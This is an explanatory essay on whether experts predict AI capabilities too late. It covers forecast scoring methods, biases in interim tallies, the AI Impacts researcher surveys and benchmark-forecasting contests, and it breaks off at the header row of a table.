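# Why experts predict AI capabilities too late, and how to correct their forecasts

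## How a forecast can be too slow, and how that is measured

Participants in a 2022 tournament on global risks predicted when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for secondary-school students. AI systems performed at gold level in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly on world affairs) had given this outcome a 2.3 percent chance, and domain experts had given it 8.6 percent.

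A forecast of AI capabilities states when AI systems will be able to do a given thing, or how well they will do it by a given date. The forecasts come from surveys of researchers, prize contests, standing panels and people who publish predictions under their own names. A milestone is an ability whose arrival can be dated, such as the Olympiad medal. People often summarize the record by saying that experts expect milestones too late. The Olympiad case fits that summary, but neither one case nor, less obviously, a long list of such cases can establish it. The reason has to do with what forecasters commit themselves to and how analysts score them.

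### Dates, scores and probabilities

Some forecasts give a date for a milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when a standing panel, surveyed in spring 2026, expected AI to complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80 percent success. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Each person's answer was itself a median, the date they thought equally likely to be too early or too late. A date forecast is an undershoot, meaning it predicts slower progress than occurs, if the milestone arrives before the date, and an overshoot if the milestone arrives after it.

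Other forecasts predict a score on a given day. The same panel estimated the longest software task that AI would complete at 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, and the median estimate was 3.4 hours. More often the score is the percentage solved on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for testing AI systems. For these forecasts, an undershoot is a predicted score below the true one. Such questions are resolved, or settled, by written criteria, and small details such as the deadline can change how accurate a forecast looks. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which the record on a mathematics benchmark jumped on the day the questions resolved. *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) calls the timing a coincidence, but the forecasters would have looked much better if the deadline had been one day earlier.

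The Olympiad figures are probabilities that an event will happen by a deadline. A single outcome can't prove that such a probability was too low, since events with an 8.6 percent chance happen about one time in twelve. The error shows only over many questions, when more events happen than the sum of their stated probabilities.

The date form and the probability form of a question can produce different forecasts. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalyzed a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents gave the number of years until an even chance of this, and their median was 20 years. Others gave the probability that it would happen within 20 years, and their median was 30 percent. So the same population of researchers looks slower or faster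 depending on the wording, even before the outcome is known.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's stated probabilities imply. For example, events given a 30 percent chance should happen about 30 percent of the time. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) includes an early check of this kind on 85 rain forecasts. When the stated chance of rain was between 40 and 59 percent, it rained 29 percent of the time. When it was 80 percent or more, it rained half the time. The forecaster could tell wetter occasions from drier ones but overestimated the chance of rain at nearly every level.

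Calibration alone is a weak virtue. In a place where it rains on three days in ten, someone who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated and no use to anyone with a picnic to plan. The score that Brier proposed also rewards telling the days apart. In its usual modern form it is the average squared gap between the probability and what happened:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

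where $f_i$ is the stated probability and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives three milestones chances of 10, 40 and 80 percent, and the 10 percent and 80 percent ones arrive. The squared gaps are 0.81, 0.16 and 0.04, and the average is 0.34. Almost all of that comes from the one long shot that came in. For comparison, a perfect record scores 0, a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25, and random numbers score about 0.33.

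The squares are there for a reason. If an event's true chance is $p$ and the forecaster says $f$, the expected penalty works out to $p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$, which is smallest when $f = p$. Exaggerating in either direction costs points on average, so the honest number is the best one to give. (Brier's original version adds up the errors for "rain" and for "no rain" and so runs from 0 to 2. Scores from the two versions cannot be compared without halving the old ones.)

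The Brier score doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or too low, because squaring removes the sign of the error. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) gives an example from Metaculus, a website where thousands of people post forecasts. On yes-or-no questions about AI, the crowd scored 0.2027, almost the same as the 0.2032 expected from a perfectly calibrated crowd stating the same probabilities. Yet the crowd had expected too many developments. Its probabilities implied that about 17.5 out of 41 would happen, and only 11 did.

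### Testing for direction

The more general test for directional bias uses the forecaster's whole distribution. Suppose a forecaster gives a benchmark score a 90 percent chance of ending up below 60. If the result is 60, it sits at position 0.9 in that distribution. The position is $u = F(y)$, the probability the forecaster had put on values up to the outcome $y$. The analyst repeats this for every question and looks at how the positions are spread between 0 and 1.

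For a calibrated forecaster, the outcomes' positions in the forecast distribution spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a tenth of them in each tenth of the range. If they cluster near 1, scores keep coming in higher than expected, and the forecaster is predicting too low. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes the resulting histogram as triangular. Dates work the other way, since an early arrival sits near 0, so analysts flip one kind before pooling the two. Clustering at both ends means that the forecaster's ranges are too narrow. Dillon's numeric questions look like this. Of 16 outcomes, eight pointed to faster progress than the crowd expected and eight to slower, but only two fell within the middle half of the stated distribution, where about eight should have. Those forecasters were overconfident, but they didn't lean toward faster or slower progress.

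Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, ran the test on 69 resolved questions from a contest with prize money. Across all the questions, the positions were statistically indistinguishable from an even spread, but only because opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated both computing hardware and the number of research papers. Prieto is rightly wary of reading much into the overestimates, since one of the measures was the total computing power of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations and have little to do with AI.

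The test assumes that outcomes are roughly independent, which AI outcomes rarely are. One new training method can raise scores on several benchmarks in the same season, so eight undershoots in a year may amount to two or three separate surprises. Adding forecasters doesn't help much, because it cancels errors that vary from person to person but leaves any bias they all share.

### Why a list of early arrivals proves little

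A group of calibrated forecasters might give each of ten milestones a median date ten years away and a 25 percent chance of arriving within five years. They would then expect two or three of the milestones to arrive in the first five years. If three do, the result matches their forecasts, even though all three arrived at least five years before their median dates. An article could accurately report those early arrivals, but they would not show that experts are far too slow.

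But at year five, no milestone can be late yet. Any that has arrived is early by construction, and those that will take more than ten years are missing from the list because they are still open. Forecasters who expected far too much would also produce a list of early milestones, only a shorter one.

We can check whether forecasts were too slow by adding up the probabilities the forecasters gave for each of the ten milestones arriving by today, and comparing the total with the number that arrived. Here the total is 2.5, and three milestones arrived. Six arrivals would have been good evidence that the forecasts were too slow, because if the forecasts were sound and the milestones independent, six or more would arrive only about 2 percent of the time.

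In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) analyzes this problem in general. Lehmann simulated 100,000 events and a perfect forecaster who knew each one's true probability of happening by its deadline, then checked the forecaster's calibration at ten points in time, using only the events already settled. At every check before the last deadline had passed, the forecaster's probabilities appeared too low. The effect also appeared in real data from Metaculus. Only 35 of 2,018 settled events had deadlines still in the future, but including them raised the apparent frequency of events, relative to the forecasts, by about 1.5 percentage points. The same problem arises outside technology. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake probabilities for California, and in 2019 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck an area where it had put the chance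 of a major one below 10 percent. We can't tell whether the forecasts were bad until 2038, when the areas without a major earthquake will count too.

Lehmann's fix is to drop every forecast whose deadline has not passed, even if the event has already happened. Lehmann adds that the better fix is to collect a probability for each year from the start, which allows a fair count at any time. With only a median date, the analyst has to wait or guess the rest of the probability curve.

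Dillon's date questions show how much the correction can matter. Seven of 41 had resolved, and six of the seven had come early, five of them before the date by which the crowd had given just a 25 percent chance. Taken alone that is a striking record of undershooting. Dillon then counted the open questions as well:

| Chance the crowd had given of arrival by then | Questions | Reached |
|---|---|---|
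| 75% or more | 5 | 2 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 |
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |

Even at the lowest probability in each band, the first three rows add up to nearly six expected arrivals, but there were only four. If anything, the crowd was too optimistic, though the sample is tiny and one of the open questions arguably should have counted as reached. The thirty low-probability questions don't help settle this, because their probabilities could add up to anything from almost zero to seven.

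Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, applied the same count to 32 milestones that AI researchers had dated in 2016. Their answers implied that about nine would arrive by early 2023, and Levermore judged that ten had, with a plausible range of 7 to 15. The count was close to the forecast, though a list of only the ten that arrived would have led to a different conclusion.

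A record score can only go up, so a forecast of one can be proved too low before its deadline, but not too high. In late 2025 experts gave a median forecast of 33 percent for the best score by the end of 2030 on a set of hard programming problems. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* points out that the final answer can now only be that or higher, so the median was very probably too low. If an expert forecast 90 percent, nobody can show that this was too high until the deadline, so an interim review of such questions will find the underestimates first.

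### Which forecasts people hear about

Publicity further biases the record, because forecasts that AI beats by years get more attention than forecasts that turn out about right. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states that AI has "consistently surprised experts for over a decade", and its evidence includes the mathematics and general-knowledge benchmarks in Steinhardt's contest, where forecasters predicted far too little progress. But on another of the contest's four benchmarks, which tests whether image classifiers withstand deliberately altered pictures, progress was slower than predicted. A single vivid miss can also affect readers strongly. One reader of *AI forecasting one year in* commented that it had made them gloomier about AI than anything else on the site that year, "perhaps for no particularly good reason".

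The choice of questions also matters, because people who build benchmarks want them to be hard now and to leave room for improvement. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models score between 0.1 and 10 percent at the start. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) criticizes task writers who start with a prompt that works and delete words until the model fails. If the best score on a test starts at 5 percent, it can fall by at most 5 points but rise by as much as 95, so nearly all the largest errors will be forecasts that were too low, even if the forecasters are sound. Measuring where each result falls in the forecaster's probability distribution corrects for this, because a sensible distribution for such a test is lopsided too.

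Benchmarks are an unrepresentative sample of what AI might do, because they consist of tasks that someone could write down and grade. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a review of ten forecasts for the year, notes in a footnote that its tasks were picked partly for being easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. By August, AI had solved the hardest problem of that summer's Olympiad, which the review had given an 80 percent chance. AI was still far from being able to organize a wedding for 100 guests, which the review had given a 20 percent chance. Even if forecasters underestimate AI on tasks like the Olympiad problem, it is an open question whether they also do so on tasks like organizing a wedding.

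### Ability in a test and use in the economy

People also confuse what an AI system can do in a test with what it is used for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a score of 90 percent on a programming benchmark does not mean that a model can build working software. Even real ability may go unused or unrecorded. The 2016 survey that Levermore scored asked when tasks would be "feasible", meaning that a well-funded laboratory could do them within a year if it chose to, and told respondents to ignore whether it would. Levermore could count only what laboratories had made public, so the tally of ten may be low. Dillon likewise found questions on which forecasts counted as too fast because scores had not risen, but apparently nobody had tried to raise them.

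Prieto's results suggest something like a pattern in which forecasters are too slow about test scores and too fast about everything else, but a later survey does not fit it. Its 421 respondents, most of them fairly junior and expecting rapid progress, made forecasts for the end of 2025 and came close on most of the benchmarks they were asked about. They were too slow about revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of three leading AI companies was $16 billion, while the true figure was $30.4 billion. They were too fast about public concern, expecting 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the share that did.

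## Surveys of AI researchers checked against events

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The questions barely changed between rounds, so the surveys show what researchers expected and how those expectations changed.

Levermore's comparison of about nine expected arrivals with ten judged to have happened used the 2016 survey round. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues describe that round in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Respondents dated 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to winning at poker, and the arrival of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Taken together, they gave 20 of the 32 tasks at least an even chance within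 ten years. Grace and colleagues pointed out that the experts' accuracy would therefore become clear fairly soon.

### How three numbers become a date

No respondent simply named a year. Some stated how many years it would be until a task had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. Others were given three fixed horizons, such as 10, 20 and 50 years, and stated a probability for each. To turn three answers into a continuous forecast, Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, and picked the curve that passed closest to the person's three points. Then they averaged everybody's curves:

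$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(t;\,k_i,\theta_i)$$

Here $F(t;\,k_i,\theta_i)$ is the probability respondent $i$ gives to the task becoming feasible within $t$ years, $k_i$ and $\theta_i$ set the shape and scale of that respondent's curve, and $n$ is the number of respondents. The published date is the year in which the average probability reaches 50 percent.

A gamma curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs toward 100 percent. It can't represent "never", which hardly matters for high-school essays, or "already", which matters more because the later rounds kept all 32 tasks whether or not AI could do them by then. The fixed horizons also do a poor job of separating near-term forecasts. Someone who expects good AI essays next year and someone who expects them in eight years will both put nearly 100 percent on the ten-year horizon.

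### Were the 2016 forecasts accurate?

Levermore gave the 2016 forecasts a Brier score of 0.19, then calculated how they would have scored with longer or shorter timelines. The score would have worsened to 0.25 if the researchers had put every task 1.2 times further away, and to 0.21 if they had put every task 1.2 times nearer. A factor of 1.5 in either direction gave 0.26 or 0.27. Shuffling the forecasts at random among the tasks gave 0.31, so the researchers evidently knew something about which tasks would come first. These scores suggest that the forecasts' timing was nearly right, and Levermore took them as a slight reason to trust the forecasts for tasks still open.

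However, a forecaster could have come close to the same score without reading the task descriptions. Nine expected arrivals out of 32 tasks is an average chance of 28 percent, and giving every task that chance would have scored 0.22.

Levermore's own caveats weaken the result further. Levermore scored the tasks without fitted curves, entering 10 percent for any task whose 10 percent date had passed but whose 50 percent date had not, although the real probability could have been anything up to 49 percent. Twenty of the 32 tasks fell into that band, so the researchers' answers fit any expected total from 6 to 17, and 9 is an estimate by eye. The number of tasks achieved is also uncertain, with a range of 7 to 15. The researchers could therefore have expected 7 tasks and seen 14, which would make their forecasts much too late, or expected 15 and seen 8, which would make them much too early.

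Levermore scored only the answers from people who were asked for the year in which a task would reach a given probability. The other respondents gave probabilities for fixed horizons, none of which had yet passed. People asked for years tend to give earlier dates, as Adamczewski found in the 2023 round, but not always. Among ten tasks that Levermore compared, the fixed-horizon answers were later for five, the same for three and earlier for two. Including them would still probably have lowered the expected count and made the group seem to expect slower progress.

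Another choice had the opposite effect. Because "feasible" allowed a laboratory up to a year to do a task, Levermore compared the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey with what AI had publicly done after six and a half. Without this allowance, the expected count would be higher and the researchers' forecasts would look slightly more premature.

The overall score also combines errors in opposite directions. Levermore judged that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in text and programming, and slower in games and robotics. Prieto found that errors in contest forecasts offset each other in a similar way, between benchmark scores and measures such as computing hardware. This partly resolves the dispute over the 2016 survey, because defenders can fairly say that the researchers were about right on average across the whole list, while critics can also be right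 that they expected progress in language too late.

### Essays, questions and code

The table compares the 2016 survey's 50 percent dates for seven language and programming tasks with the first well-known systems that might fairly be credited with doing them. Nobody defined success in advance, so the dates in the last column are approximate.

| Task | Expected in 2016 | Arguably achieved |
|---|---|---|
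| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | 2021 (OpenAI's Codex) |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 2024 | 2022 (OpenAI's Whisper) |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | 2022 (ChatGPT) |
| Give good answers to factual questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2022 (ChatGPT) |
| Translate about as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | 2023 (GPT-4) |
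| Answer open-ended factual questions from the web better than an expert | 2026 | 2023 or later (chatbots with web search) |
| Answer simple factual questions from the web better than an expert | 2023 | 2023 or later (chatbots with web search) |

Most of these milestones came one to four years early, on forecasts that looked seven to ten years ahead. Respondents therefore underestimated progress moderately, though AI answered simple factual questions on time at best. The seven rows are not independent, because large language models account for nearly all of them. The largest error was in mathematics, where the 2016 respondents expected AI to take 34 years, until 2050, to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for North American undergraduates. AI systems reached that level in 2025.

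The forecasts from the 2022 round are harder to excuse, since its 738 respondents had already seen two years of capable language models. Grace (2022) announced the first results on 4 August 2022. The forecast date for machines outperforming humans at every task had moved only from 2061 to 2059. Respondents also estimated again when AI would be able to do the same 32 tasks, and they still placed essay writing and factual question answering in the future. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, less than four months after the announcement.

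The size of that error depends partly on the curve-fitting. The fitted curve always puts the published date after the survey, so the date could not reflect the view of a respondent who thought AI could already write a decent school essay. The method therefore accounts for some of the apparent undershoot in 2022. It does not explain the long-range forecast, which six years of progress in language had brought forward by only two years.

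### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

That changed in the next round. In the fall of 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers, having widened the population from two publication venues to six. The date for every task moved 13 years closer. (The 2022 figure appears below as 2060 because small changes to the code and data cleaning shifted it by a year.)

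| Round | Respondents | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Every occupation automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The columns give 50 percent dates for machines being able to do every task and every occupation. An occupation is made of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. Yet the date for occupations is about 70 years later than the date for tasks in the 2023 survey, and more than 70 years later in the earlier rounds. The occupation date moved 48 years earlier in 2023, but only to 2116.

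Different people answered the two questions, 1,714 about tasks and 774 about occupations, so no individual necessarily held both views. There is a similar puzzle in the 2016 answers, where respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to do every task better than humans within 30 years. When asked separately when machines could do an AI researcher's job, respondents from the same region said 109 years.

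Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and offer several possible explanations. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others on truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking through real jobs may have made people more cautious. They may also have pictured physical work, or the time employers take to adopt a technology, although the instructions told them to consider only feasibility. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi argues that respondents hadn't thought very hard about it, because anyone who believed both dates would have to expect AI that does everything better than people, including AI research, while the world carries on more or less normally for several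 generations.

Forecasts also depend on whether a survey asks for years or probabilities. In 2023, asking for years put a 50 percent chance of AI being able to do every task 17 years away, while asking for probabilities put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 is a compromise between the two, and nobody knows which format produces better forecasts.

Rewording the question moves the answer by decades, so we can't use the surveys to tell whether researchers' long-range dates are five or ten years too late. Adamczewski advises against reporting a single year and combines the answers about tasks and occupations into one range, from a 20 percent chance by 2048 to an 80 percent chance by 2103. That is a more honest summary, but the range is so wide that events will take a very long time to contradict it.

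Changes between rounds are more informative, because the same wording biases answers in roughly the same direction each time. Even the slower format in 2023, at 34 years, gave an earlier date than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022, so wording is unlikely to explain the 13-year shift. Grace and colleagues also found no notable effect from adding the extra venues.

The shift looks like a late correction, with almost no movement from 2016 to 2022 and then a large jump once ChatGPT had made the progress obvious. But across the 32 narrow tasks, the average date moved only one year earlier between 2022 and 2023, and for 11 of those tasks the date moved later.

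### Asking the same people twice

A change between two surveys might mean only that different people answered. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) therefore went back in late 2019 to the 352 researchers who had been surveyed in 2016. Of these, 84 replied, and the team could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. The year by which the group gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task had moved from 2062 to 2076.

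So the predicted date had moved 14 years later, despite three years of progress. With 49 people the change could easily be chance, and Zhang and colleagues report that it is not statistically significant. Still, there is no sign that these researchers had noticed their forecasts were too late and were correcting them.

The same study asked a fresh sample, with 296 usable responses, about an easier milestone, when machines could do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Respondents gave this a 50 percent chance of happening by 2060. When Zhang and colleagues reprocessed the 2016 answers by the same method, the 50 percent date for the harder milestone, doing every task better, was 2058. Either the new respondents expected somewhat slower progress, or people give much the same date for "human-level" machines however the term is defined.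 The gap between the dates for tasks and occupations suggests that definitions sometimes matter, but also that respondents react more to the overall impression a question gives than to its logic.

The 2019 respondents were more optimistic about concrete tasks than the 2016 respondents. They expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, while the 2016 group had said 2059. (Grace and colleagues originally published 2049 for the same 2016 answers. The ten-year difference is presumably because Zhang and colleagues pool individual curves differently.) The 2019 group also gave earlier dates for assembling a LEGO set and composing a hit song. Researchers apparently came to expect particular achievements sooner without changing their minds about when machines would match people overall.

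### A long-unsolved problem in mathematics

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026. Its paper *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarizes the respondents' expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

The researchers' forecasts for mathematics were probably far too late. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that their median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. The Millennium problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, the month the survey results came out, though formal validation could take several years.

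The 2023 survey described the task as solving "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", such as a Millennium problem, and its respondents expected this in 27 years, or about 2050. If the wording stayed the same, researchers surveyed in 2024 expected the milestone slightly later than those surveyed in 2023, despite the headline.

If the result holds, it came unusually early compared with the forecast. If the chance of a solution were the same every year, a median forecast of 30 years would imply about a 4 percent chance of one in the first 21 months, which is when the result came. The pooled forecast may have implied a higher chance than this, since averaging in a few respondents who expected an early solution raises the near-term probability. The result also surprised people outside the survey. Todd, who had argued publicly in 2025 that progress would be fast, had put the chance of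 such a result by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

### What kind of answers these are

The surveys' main advantage is breadth. Respondents to the first one came from 43 countries and included many highly cited researchers as well as people early in their careers. Most of those invited did not reply, 79 percent in 2016 and, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 85 percent in 2023. Those who did not reply in 2016 had more citations on average (4,528 against 2,741) and more years in the field. Among respondents, neither citations nor seniority predicted when they thought machines would surpass humans, which makes this difference less of a concern. Grace and colleagues also left the survey's subject out of the invitation, so that people with strong views about AI's future would not be the first to volunteer.

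Forecasts varied much more with where respondents had studied than with how eminent they were. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in North America predicted that machines would outperform humans at every task in 74 years, while those who had been undergraduates in Asia predicted 30. By 2023 the gap between Asia and everywhere else was down to 11 years. A survey of only a few well-known American laboratories would have missed this difference, and any report of "what experts think" depends heavily on which experts replied.

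It is harder to get busy people to answer carefully. The 2016 survey took about 12 minutes and offered a reward for finishing, but nothing extra for accuracy. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they had thought about the arrival of human-level machines before the survey, a third answered "very little" or "a little". The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues received 524 responses, but 214 left out the forecasting questions. Another 12 gave lower probabilities for later deadlines, which is inconsistent because an event that has happened by one date has also happened by any later date.

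Researchers who know the technology well may still be guessing when they date a milestone in a minute or two. Grace and colleagues also acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research and may lack general forecasting skill. When answers are this quick, it is hard to know whether a late date reflects a considered view that progress will be slow or just a round number that felt distant enough. Haste alone doesn't explain why the language milestones came earlier than predicted, because hasty guesses can be too early as well as too late.

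Deciding whether a milestone has been met takes considerable judgment. One of the 32 tasks is to provide telephone banking as well as human operators can, "without annoying customers more than humans". The 2016 respondents expected AI to do this by 2024. Banks now use AI on the telephone, but nobody specified which customers to ask, how annoyed they could be, or who would ask them.

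## Contests to predict benchmark scores

Forecasting contests avoid some of the surveys' weaknesses. Contestants predict a number, the deadlines are close enough that the predictions can be checked, and contestants can win prizes for accuracy. If haste or vague questions led researchers to expect language and mathematics milestones too late, contestants should have made smaller errors.

### Four benchmarks on Hypermind

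Steinhardt's contest opened in August 2021 on Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate forecasts, and took entries until the end of September. Participants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH contains problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. Something-Something V2 tests video recognition. The fourth tests whether a system still correctly labels small pictures from the CIFAR-10 collection after they have been altered to fool it.

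Participants gave probability distributions, so a result can be compared with their range as well as with their central forecast. These are the percentages for the first deadline, as *AI forecasting one year in* reports them:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Within the 90 percent interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7 | 50.3 | No, far above it |
| MMLU | 57.1 | 67.5 | No, above it |
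| Something-Something V2 (video) | 73.0 | 75.3 | Yes, toward the top |
| CIFAR-10 with altered pictures | 70.4 | 66.6 | Yes, toward the bottom |

The forecasts were too high on one vision benchmark and too low on the other, but neither miss was large. The evidence that forecasters underestimated progress comes from the two language-model benchmarks, especially MATH. They had predicted scores on MATH of 21 percent for 2023, 31 percent for 2024 and 52 percent for 2025, but the record had nearly reached their 2025 forecast by the first deadline.

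These forecasts had seemed bold. The best score on MATH in 2021 was 6.9 percent, and the paper that introduced the benchmark had warned that accuracy was rising very slowly as models grew. Steinhardt wrote at the time that his own range for 2025 might not have included 50 percent.

Almost all of the error came from the jump in the MATH record just before the deadline, caused by a single paper on Google's language model Minerva. *Language models surprised us* (Cotra, 2023) reports that the best published score until then was still about 7 percent, so with a slightly earlier deadline the same forecast would have been about 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low.

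That makes the central forecast hard to judge, but the range was clearly too narrow. Cotra notes that participants thought a score above 20 percent was extremely unlikely, although few teams had yet tried the benchmark. One reader of Steinhardt's post pointed to LAMBADA, an older language test on which the best score rose from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year of its release. The reader acknowledged the benefit of hindsight, but thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80 percent on MATH more than a 5 percent chance.

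The forecasters may not have tried very hard, because the prizes were small. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for all four years, or about $20 per question for each of the 60 to 70 participants. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought there was a 40 percent chance that a wider limit would have brought the MMLU result inside Lifland's own 90 percent interval. For MATH, Lifland was 90 percent sure that the result would still have been above the 95th percentile.

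Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong track record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 for a separate forecast, and their software had no such limit. They gave only a one-in-four chance that the MATH record would be above 50.3 percent in 2026, but it reached that score in 2022. Better pay and better software did not prevent the forecast from being too low, at least on this question.

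### The second year

In July 2022, shortly after the Minerva result, Steinhardt registered forecasts for the record scores on MATH and MMLU as of 30 June 2023. The MATH record on that date was 69.6 percent, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, and the MMLU record was 86.4 percent, at the 66th. Steinhardt compared these forecasts with other people's in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The Metaculus crowd, which expected slightly faster progress, did about as well or a little better.

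Hypermind's forecasters had four more weeks than Steinhardt and did worse. They were close on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far above their range. In July, their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5 percent, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two methods already published by then would have scored 74.2 percent. At least one participant skipped the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's score months before the public did.

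The MATH result also depended on the contest's rules. The paper that set the record described a further technique worth about 10 points, but Steinhardt didn't count it because its training data broke the rules. A system that could run its own code reached 84.3 percent that August, but the rules would have excluded it too because they banned calculators. Under looser rules, Steinhardt's forecast would probably have been too low instead of slightly too high.

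The long-range forecasts from 2021 were far too low. The original participants predicted a score of 52 percent on MATH by June 2025, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3 percent on a 500-problem sample of the benchmark that January.

### The Metaculus tournament

Four benchmarks are too few to establish a general bias. In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded Steinhardt's contest, had commissioned 111 questions from Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved. The questions covered benchmark scores, computing power, the number of papers in various research fields, and economic measures such as the stock-market value of technology companies.

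Prieto tested for bias by finding where each result fell in the crowd's final forecast distribution, after reversing the questions on which a lower number meant faster progress. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed spread of positions and an even one, found no significant bias across the 69 questions. The test could easily have missed a modest bias, because with 69 independent questions the gap has to reach about 16 percentage points to be significant at the usual 5 percent level.

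Prieto's comparison of the categories showed the opposite errors that had cancelled out in the pooled figures. The average position was significantly higher for benchmarks than for computing power or paper counts. The confidence intervals for benchmarks and economic measures overlapped slightly, but in a regression all three other categories differed from benchmarks with p-values below 0.01.

The evidence is weaker than those p-values suggest. Benchmarks had the most questions, so the other three categories had at most 17 each on average, and the outcomes of many of those questions had a common cause. A shortage of graphics chips after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners raised prices and caused the largest forecasting errors on computing power. In a discussion of the results, Prieto called the evidence of bias outside benchmarks much weaker for this reason, but was about 80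 percent confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress. Prieto added that forecasters had probably already learned from that error.

The forecasts were not very accurate either. Metaculus scored them by how much probability density they put on the true value, compared with a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the whole permitted range:

$$S = \log_2 \frac{f(y)}{u(y)}$$

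Here $f(y)$ is the forecast's density at the result $y$, and $u(y)$ is the density of the even spread. Higher scores are better, and zero means the forecast did no better than the even spread. The tournament's average was 0.70, so forecasts typically put about 1.6 times as much density on the result as the even spread did. Across all numeric questions on the site, the average was 2.17, or about 4.5 times as much density.

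About 70 percent of the forecasts beat the even spread, which is better than it sounds. Peter Mühlbacher, who worked for Metaculus, pointed out that someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice beats an even spread only two times in three, because unlikely totals sometimes come up. He also thought the comparison with the rest of the site was unfair, since many of the AI questions closed more than a year before the answer was known, while most Metaculus questions close much nearer the event.

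When forecasters did expect too much, they were often badly wrong. More results fell below the 10th percentile of their forecasts than between the 10th and the 50th, though the higher range would have held four times as many if the forecasts had been well calibrated. Accuracy did not differ measurably with the number of forecasters, which ranged from 25 to 100, or with the time between a question's closing and its resolution.

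### A survey of people who expected fast progress

AI Digest, which publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI, asked people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025. It found its 421 respondents mainly through Twitter, a mailing list and the organizers' own networks (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). They were an unusual group. Epoch AI reports that 73 percent claimed some experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and that three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from human-level machines. Half expected such machines by 2030, while the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 had said 2047, though for a definition that more clearly included physical work.

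| Benchmark | Best score when the survey ran | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80 percent intervals containing the result |
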